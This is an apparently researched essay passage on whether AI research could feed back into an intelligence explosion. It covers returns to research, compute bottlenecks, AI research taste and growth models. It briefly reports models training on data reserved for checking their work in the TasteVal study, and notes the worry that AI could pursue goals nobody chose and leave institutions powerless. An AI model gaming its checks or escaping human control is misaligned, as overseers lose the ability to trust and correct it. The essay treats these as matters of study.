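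Damien Sullivan went further in the 1998 debate. He argued that much of what people expect from superintelligence has already happened, because markets and companies combine human minds into something more capable than any single mind. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. He thought linking brains directly would transform individual lives, but whole societies would continue much as before, only more efficiently. Nearly three decades later, Evans and colleagues' picture of a society of AI agents has much in common with his view.

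But people could lose control even if their needs stayed the same. Rabbits' needs haven't changed, but people now decide where the fields and roads go. Vinge also used rabbits to argue that a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". Companies already have superhuman abilities in Sullivan's sense, but they are made up of people, who get tired, change sides and refuse orders. A company made up of AI agents would lack that check, even if its name, products and legal form stayed the same.

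Durable institutions would not make the future more normal either. If the century after 1925 were compressed into a decade, a government that took office in 1925 for four years would face the Second World War, the atomic bomb and the Cuban missile crisis before the next election. The situation would be strange because elections kept their usual schedule while events sped up. An institution could keep up by moving faster, perhaps by handing more decisions to AI, which would change who decides.

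Caplan's objection is harder to answer. He argues that there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks for the world economy ever to double in a year. If he is right, Hanson's growth rates are impossible, and factories, houses and roads would change much more slowly than software. But slow growth in physical output doesn't stop companies from copying AI workers or determine who controls them. A country whose economy grew at 4% a year could still leave most of its management, research and policing to AI. Caplan's bottlenecks therefore do more to limit how fast the world changes than to limit what it becomes or who controls it.

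MacAskill and Moorhouse think who holds power could change even if AI did exactly as it was told. A small group with exclusive use of a superintelligence might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, whose ability to refuse has long limited what rulers can do. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more that AI would pursue goals nobody had chosen. In either case, parliaments and courts could keep meeting after losing most of their power.

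### What the claim predicts

A claim that the world will be strange in some unspecified way can never be proved wrong. Hanson ran into this problem in 1998, when he tried to get Vinge to defend a definite theory. Vinge reduced his view to saying that technology would probably produce superhuman intelligence before long, and that progress would then be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow when superhumans arrived.

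Yudkowsky and Soares answer by separating easy predictions from hard ones. They think it is easy to predict that, in the very long run, some civilization or its machines will harvest the stars for a purpose, but hard to predict which civilization or what purpose. Similarly, someone can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game without predicting how. Nobody alive can check a prediction about the very long run, so the claim needs tests that could be checked sooner. The table gives one for each kind of strangeness, assuming an intelligence explosion has already taken place.

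| | Mainstream forecast | Strangeness claim | Evidence against the claim ten years after an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | A few decades of technical change take a few decades | Many fields go through several decades of change within ten years | Most fields have advanced at about the rate of 2000 to 2025 |
| Content | Most workers are people with better tools | AI that owners copy, speed up and delete does most of the work, and laws and wages have changed to match | Companies still recruit, train and pay people for most work |
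| Control | People make the important decisions, with advice from AI | AI systems, or the few people who control them, make most of them | Governments and managers still understand what AI proposes and often overrule it |

Each row could turn out differently. If AI designed drugs in days but hospitals, employers and governments worked much as they do now, the claim would have failed on content and control but partly succeeded on pace. The claim also implies that many changes would happen at the same time, so it would look weak if the only large change were very cheap software.

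This argument does not predict emulated brains, an economy that doubles every month, or any particular date. If no intelligence explosion happens, an ordinary 2040 would not be evidence against it.

A strange future could still be a good one. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that even a future in which things had gone well would frighten people from the past. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade could bring much longer healthy lives and great material abundance, as well as new weapons and new kinds of tyranny. They do not argue that it would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

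Since nobody can say which of these would come first, they favour preparations useful in many different futures. They would spread data centres and access to the best AI among many democratic countries, remove the rules that stop governments from using AI well, and begin work now on the rights of digital beings and on who may claim resources in space. Some of this may prove unnecessary. But if five years might bring fifty years of change, a legislature that needs five years to write a law can't wait until it knows which preparations are needed.

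## Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

AI research gets harder as it advances, like every other kind of research. This would stop the loop only if r, the returns to research, were below 1. The most widely used estimates of r are above 1, in line with Forethought's 2025 argument. But these estimates are based on little data, and correcting their best-known flaw would lower them, perhaps to below 1.

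### Why ideas get harder to find

How fast a technology improves depends on how many researchers work on it and how much each one contributes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Its best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each one contributes less than an eighteenth as much.

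The easiest discoveries come first, and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Two research teams that do the same work end up with two copies of one blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

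The history of chips suggests that a technology can improve fast enough to sustain a feedback loop even when research productivity is falling steeply. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times in the same period. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, close to the figure that Davidson and colleagues use for chips.

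Some newer evidence challenges the idea that research has become less productive. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper based on US Census Bureau data, studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It found that the returns to research had risen sharply, but that new ideas also made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. These findings are compatible with Bloom's, because each firm's research can pay off well while making part of its rivals' earlier work obsolete. The industry as a whole then advances slowly, and the feedback loop depends on the progress of the whole field.

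### Estimating r from research papers

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. They compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how quickly the field's software had become more efficient.

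Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

If the model and the data are right, there is a 90% chance r lies within the interval and a 5% chance it lies below it. The chance that r is under 1 is therefore less than 5% for language models, but between 5% and 50% for each of the other two fields. When the interval includes values on both sides of 1, the data don't settle whether the loop would fizzle out, and Ho and Whitfill give several reasons to doubt the data.

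Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. If the number of omitted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, total effort grew more slowly than it seemed and the true r is higher than estimated, while faster growth would mean r is lower.

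The measure of software quality is no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume software improved at a constant pace. Models that reason step by step before answering may have changed that pace.

### A suspiciously high λ

The exponent for research labour, λ, averages 1.40 across the three fields, well above the theoretical limit of 1. Taken literally, this means that each researcher becomes more productive as more people join the field. That could happen for a while in a young field, as people start to share tools, but it is an odd result because λ is meant to capture duplicated work.

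The most likely explanation is that the data can't separate λ from β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. When software improves at a steady rate, only the ratio of λ to β affects the fit, so λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 fit the data exactly as well as λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that they can't estimate each exponent well on its own, but hope that the ratio, r, is more reliable.

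That may be too optimistic, because papers don't measure computing power. If more compute helped researchers make discoveries, the equation attributes the extra progress to their labour. This makes it look more productive than it was, which raises the estimates of both r and λ.

### Separating labour from compute

Nobody has seen how fast software would improve on a fixed stock of chips, because AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. The same difficulty arises in the wider economy. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024) attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to growth in research inputs other than labour.

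Ho and Whitfill's other method includes compute directly. It uses figures from OpenAI for the period after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of its research costs, so Ho and Whitfill gave it two-thirds of the weight. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

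Even this figure is for a company whose compute keeps growing. In a software explosion only the labour grows, and labour has a third of the weight, so Ho and Whitfill divide r by three. This brings all their central estimates below 1. The estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. The right penalty could be smaller or larger, depending on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Chan and colleagues apply no penalty in their 17-month example.

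### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

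Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, swapped its parts for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements the team didn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to only about 76.

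Most of the missing gains seem to come from scale. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The team extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimates that the switch to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Developers also learned to train models on more data relative to their size, which reduced it by another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

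In total, this reconstruction explains a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings (88%) come from the two changes that become more valuable with scale.

So measured efficiency can keep improving for years without a new idea. Gundlach's team calculate that if developers train the same design every year with a growing budget, its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, only because its advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. The design shows no improvement compared with an ordinary transformer.

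In a software explosion this source of progress would stop, because the chips would be fixed. AI researchers might still invent something as important as the transformer, and it would bring a large immediate gain with today's compute. But unlike the transformer's, that gain wouldn't keep growing. Such an invention would also be harder to spot, because an idea that works well only at large scale may look mediocre in a small experiment.

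The exact numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the leading models of 2023 were thousands of times larger. Someone might also find a better way to train large LSTMs, which would narrow the gap. But when Gundlach's team made the difference between the trends 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains.

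### How fast AI software improves

Any estimate of r also depends on how fast software improves, and researchers disagree widely about that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain".

The table shows how much this matters. The last column combines each estimate with the growth of about 3.2-fold a year in OpenAI's research input, before any penalty for fixed compute.

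| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, up to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.64 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, up to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 0.90 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Chan and colleagues | 6.3-fold | 1.60 |
| Epoch AI, tenfold case | 10-fold | 2.00 |

The threshold, a software gain of about 3.2-fold a year, falls in the middle of the range. Ho and Whitfill's penalty for fixed compute would put every value in the last column below 1 and raise the threshold to about 32-fold a year.

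These comparisons are rough because the estimates in the first two rows cover only a model's initial training. They also mostly cover years before the OpenAI data begin, and progress may have sped up since then.

The way developers choose their training budgets can also distort the estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the data only partly capture an algorithm's quality. If the companies with the best algorithms also train the largest models, a statistical comparison will attribute some of the algorithms' contribution to compute and make algorithmic progress look too slow. If developers with better algorithms use less compute, progress will look too fast. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this bias could cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten. Spread over a decade, a cut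 of that size would lower a yearly gain of 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold.

### When researchers are no longer scarce

Even a perfect estimate of r would be based on research teams that grew far more slowly than an AI workforce could. Trammell thinks technology has usually advanced as fast as the supply of researchers allowed, so researchers rarely lacked useful work. If he is right, we can learn little from historical data about what happens when researchers suddenly become plentiful.

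Some of the difficulty would come from experiments that depend on earlier results. If an idea takes 50 such experiments to develop, each lasting a day, the work takes 50 days whether the team has ten members or ten million. Faster chips could shorten each experiment, but more chips of the same speed would only let the team run more experiments at once.

A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they found. They would be better at this than people in some ways, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects the move from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively. After that, growth in the workforce would help only as fast as the methods for coordinating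 it improved.

If those methods improve at least as quickly as the workforce grows, Trammell's model gives the same result as the standard one, and the outcome depends on r. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

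These limits can only make an explosion less likely or slower. If software quality has historically grown more slowly than the effort behind it, the loop does not explode in Trammell's model either.

### Why r could be higher than the estimates

Most estimates of r measure how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply companies can run them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, and much of the drop comes from software. If software for running models improves faster than software for training them, the workforce could grow faster than the estimates imply.

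The estimates also mostly leave out gains made after a model's initial training, including those from further training and better tools. These gains can be large. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although such models cost much more to run.

AI researchers could also improve in ways that a headcount doesn't measure. Trammell gives the example of research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, which AI might develop much faster than people do. AI researchers would also presumably not leave to found rival companies. At present, their approaches vary much less than those of a human team of the same size, because copies of one model share the same biases. In quantum mechanics, Trammell suggests, Einstein and Bohr may have made faster progress between them than 100 copies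 of Einstein would have. But developers could eventually give AI researchers a wider variety of approaches than the human team has.

Finally, a fixed stock of chips might slow AI researchers less if they can learn more from small experiments or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, find some better algorithms without any experiments.

These are good reasons not to treat an r below 1 as established. But most of the reasons for raising r haven't been quantified, while the reasons for lowering it have. So if the number of chips is fixed, the published central estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

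### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and that experiments would now teach them more. They suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each improves an algorithm. If those with small budgets did almost as well, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle. Researchers could also check whether improvements discovered on small models still work on large ones. Gundlach's team did a version of this, but only with small models.

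Another proposal is to vary a model's algorithms and training data separately, to see how much of the progress comes from data. Ho and Whitfill think a software explosion would look less likely if most of the progress came from data, as Patel's study of initial training suggests it does. But AI can improve data too, so the loop could in principle run on those improvements.

Trammell proposes testing coordination by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently, for the same length of time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and rerun the test to see how far that point moved. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem.

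Experiments at the scale of the leading models would cost as much as the largest training runs, so only a few companies could afford them. Those companies also have data that would help outsiders estimate r. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

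## Do limits on computing power or automation stop the loop?

Even if r, the returns to research, is above 1, a software explosion could still fail. The AIs doing the research might run short of compute, or might be unable to do parts of the work. Either problem could turn runaway progress into a large speed-up that stops growing. The evidence on compute is thin and contradictory, but the evidence on automation is clearer. AI can now do most of the engineering, but it is much less reliable at deciding which research is worth doing.

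A company could also have plenty of compute for one purpose and too little for another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training their successors as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour.

### How well labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research output, however much labour is added.

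The table shows an invented example, with numbers that come from no study. Compute stays fixed, labour and compute have equal weight, and output starts at 1. The usual formula is:

output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 0.5, for example, ρ is −1. Multiplying labour by 1,000 then gives an output of 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 1,000), or just under 2. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, so in that case output is the square root of compute times labour.

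| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | 42,000 | None |

The top row is like the restaurant with one oven, where extra cooks soon have nothing to do. But a ceiling can be high enough to allow an intelligence explosion. When σ is 0.8, multiplying labour by a thousand raises output about eightfold. If AI progress sped up by the same factor, a year of progress would take a little over six weeks.

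### What companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily compute can replace labour, the more companies should have increased their compute per employee in response. In the paper's model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute.

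They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

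The answers differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, a test at that scale costs 50 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its price fell, which suggests that it was replacing labour. But the price of large experiments rose faster than pay, so if those experiments are what matters, the growing share suggests that companies couldn't replace them with more labour.

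A software explosion is plausible if both σ and r are above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires r multiplied by labour's weight in research to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill assume σ is 1 in their penalty for fixed compute.

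Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate based on all compute falls to 1.49 if they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks, even though 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

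A σ of 0.89 would still leave a lot of room for progress. In the invented example above, it gives output a ceiling of roughly 300, and a thousand times as much labour raises output about 16-fold. Whether σ is slightly above or below 1 therefore matters a great deal for growth that never ends, but much less for a few years of very fast progress. A σ near zero would be a serious obstacle to both.

### Getting more from each experiment

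More efficient software doesn't necessarily make experiments less scarce. Chan and colleagues explain that the same improvement makes experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion. If an experiment needs half as much compute, so does training today's largest model. A company can then train a model effectively twice as large, and testing an idea at the new scale takes as much compute as before.

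Smaller experiments would help if their results predicted what happens in large models. A company that learned as much from a test with a thousandth of the compute could run 1,000 times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu show that such a one-time gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. They could also move to methods that need less compute, if good ones exist.

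Another way to save compute is to choose better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill in 20 AI models on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill couldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single high-end chip.

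The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. Efficiency with compute, measured this way, had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Another year at the faster pace would multiply it by 16.

That would be a powerful way around a shortage of compute, but there are reasons for caution. Regardless of how much compute the models used, their final scores relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, clear feedback. Because every experiment ran on one chip, the results don't show whether the models' choices would work at the scale of the largest training runs.

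### Better models without bigger training runs

A fixed stock of chips would also limit how much compute a company could put into each new model. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives some reason to think that this matters less than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were more capable than every earlier model, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The largest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

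Kaplan's figures make it more plausible that AI could keep improving without larger training runs. They are weaker evidence that AI could improve without more compute for research, because Anthropic also needed compute to find and test the better algorithms. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms also become more valuable as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes an explosion on fixed chips less likely, but he thinks the effect is probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure progress by comparing each new model with a recent one, and compute doesn't grow much between the two.

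In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 and another in 2026 with three times as much compute. The 2025 algorithms would need ten times the 2025 model's compute to match the new model, so the 2026 algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they would be only 2.5 times as efficient.

Even this correction could lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, because estimates of r use the logarithm of the efficiency gain, which falls by about a quarter in this example. The numbers are invented, so the real correction could be smaller or larger. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

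### Efficiency and capability together

Most models of a software explosion start after AI has taken over all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, models the period before that, when people still do some of the research. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, he counts that as a gain in efficiency.

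For the loop to continue, AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and also take over more tasks. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks and becomes so efficient that it can do practically unlimited amounts of that work. Every human researcher can move to the remaining tenth, but that tenth still limits total output. If all the tasks were strictly necessary in fixed proportions, output could rise only tenfold. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. The ceiling is then about 370 times what the human researchers could produce alone. To keep raising it, AI has to take over more of the remaining tasks.

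Greater capability can't produce an explosion by itself either. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed number of AIs doing research has to cover more work. The company can eventually automate all its work and still have too few of these AIs to speed up further.

Tadepalli estimates a rate of return for each requirement. The efficiency return is r measured for running AI rather than training it. He estimates that software improvements make AI about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Comparing the logarithms of these two figures gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

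The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This gives a capability return of 3.45. He ran 200,000 simulations with different input values to show how uncertain these figures are.

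| | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs when both returns are above 1, which happened in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose and on old, noisy data. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. How fast efficiency improved also affected the outcome most. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

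The capability estimate may be too optimistic. It relies on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which makes them easier to automate than much of AI research.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of either could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1. If Tadepalli had counted experiment compute in his main estimate of research inputs, the efficiency return would have been about 0.8. On the other hand, the model may understate the chance of an explosion, because it would count AI becoming much better than any person at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency. The model never reaches full automation, so it doesn't cover what would happen afterwards.

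A month later, Tadepalli argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, because ideas are of little use until somebody tests them. In one of his equations, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with compute fixed, a thousand times as much labour would speed up progress about 45-fold. After allowing for growth in research compute, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

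### Research that AI still does badly

AI does its best research when somebody has defined the problem and a program can measure the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that AI agents have beaten human experts at improving models on the level of GPT-2, an early language model, and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In both cases a program scored the results.

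AI seems to have more trouble judging which research is worth doing, though this is harder to measure. *TASTE*, a test by Baig and colleagues (2026), measures this judgement separately from programming skill. But as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, it scores AI by how well its choices match experts' preferences, not by how the research turns out.

Experts can misjudge which research will succeed, so a model that agrees with them isn't necessarily right. Chan and colleagues report that AI sometimes predicts better than people which ideas will work. Jaffe and Sherburn judged models by the results of the models' experiments, and the best model beat the experts. But they gave the models a goal and asked how to reach it. Choosing what to work on requires judging which goal is more valuable, and nobody can measure that in a 40-hour experiment on one chip.

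AI may be able to learn some of this judgement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested reward models, which developers use to score AI answers during training. The leading general-purpose models did little better than chance at predicting which hypotheses scientists would prefer. A model trained on scientists' own preferences did much better, and agreed with reviewers more often than reviewers agreed with one another. But how well an AI seems to judge research can depend on the test. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored research proposals closer to a human panel's average than individual reviewers did, but was worse than they were at matching the panel's ranking.

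Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on whole research projects. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and extra chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

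The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, inadequate tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When reviews exposed serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Neither spent even half of its AI budget, although both recognized their papers weren't good enough. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

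Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. More capable models have also come out since. A larger uncertainty is how much an AI company needs this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the frontier comes from open-ended questions and how much from improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it comes from improving those results, AI could do much of the work needed for the loop even if it still writes bad papers.

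If open-ended judgement does matter, people could keep doing it while AI did the rest. In the example where people keep a tenth of the tasks, output can still rise at least tenfold if there is enough compute. But that requires ten times as many people to choose research directions ten times as fast, which is doubtful when each choice depends on the last one's results.

### Where new data would come from

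AI also needs data to learn from, but the supply of new internet text is growing too slowly. Chan and colleagues add that people may struggle to provide useful demonstrations for AI that is better than they are. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a program can check the results, as it can in much of AI research. The main uncertainty is how far this method extends to work without a clear measure of success.

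Even a clear measure needs protection from cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for invalid results and found that the most common problem was models training on data reserved for checking their work, but they found no cheating in the final submissions of the strongest models.

Open-ended research has no automatic check of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually provide one, and models could then learn from the reviewers' verdicts. In the experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and noticed many of the flaws that human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects every paper regardless of quality would have given the same verdicts.

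## How fast and how far the loop could run

Even if the loop overcomes shortages of compute, data and judgement, its effects could be small or large, depending on how quickly one improvement follows another and how much room for improvement is left. The simplest models put no limit on either, so in them capability grows to infinity.

### Solomonoff's infinity

In the toy model from the first section, each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The tidy halving is Ord's simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

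dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, and a is a constant set so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1. Each dollar therefore adds more researchers as computers get cheaper, and a larger community makes computers get cheaper faster.

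If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many AI researchers as there are human ones, and infinity comes after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5, so cutting spending 100-fold makes the wait less than five times as long.

For any of this to happen, each doubling would have to take no more research than the one before, which has not been true of Moore's law. All the research would have to speed up along with the computers, without waiting for factories or slow experiments, and computers would have to be able to improve forever. Solomonoff didn't expect that. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped working, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in 11 years. He still thought the effect would be like presenting humanity with relativity, cars, space travel,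 lasers and digital computers in a single year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that computers wouldn't need to improve exponentially, as Ord recounts. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the waits for infinitely many generations add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the waits still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The first 83 generations take ten years, and more than 12,000 follow in the next ten.

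### Improvement comes in rounds

These equations assume that improvement is continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord objects that a real loop runs in rounds. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, each step can take months.

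If every round takes a month, a year contains 12 rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end of the year. Suppose each round adds the square of the AI's present ability. In a continuous model, this kind of growth would reach infinity on a definite date. With monthly rounds, ability starting from 2 goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it never reaches infinity. The same is true if rounds get shorter, as long as they can't go below some minimum length, even one second.

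An infinite result therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord states this as a theorem. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Then:

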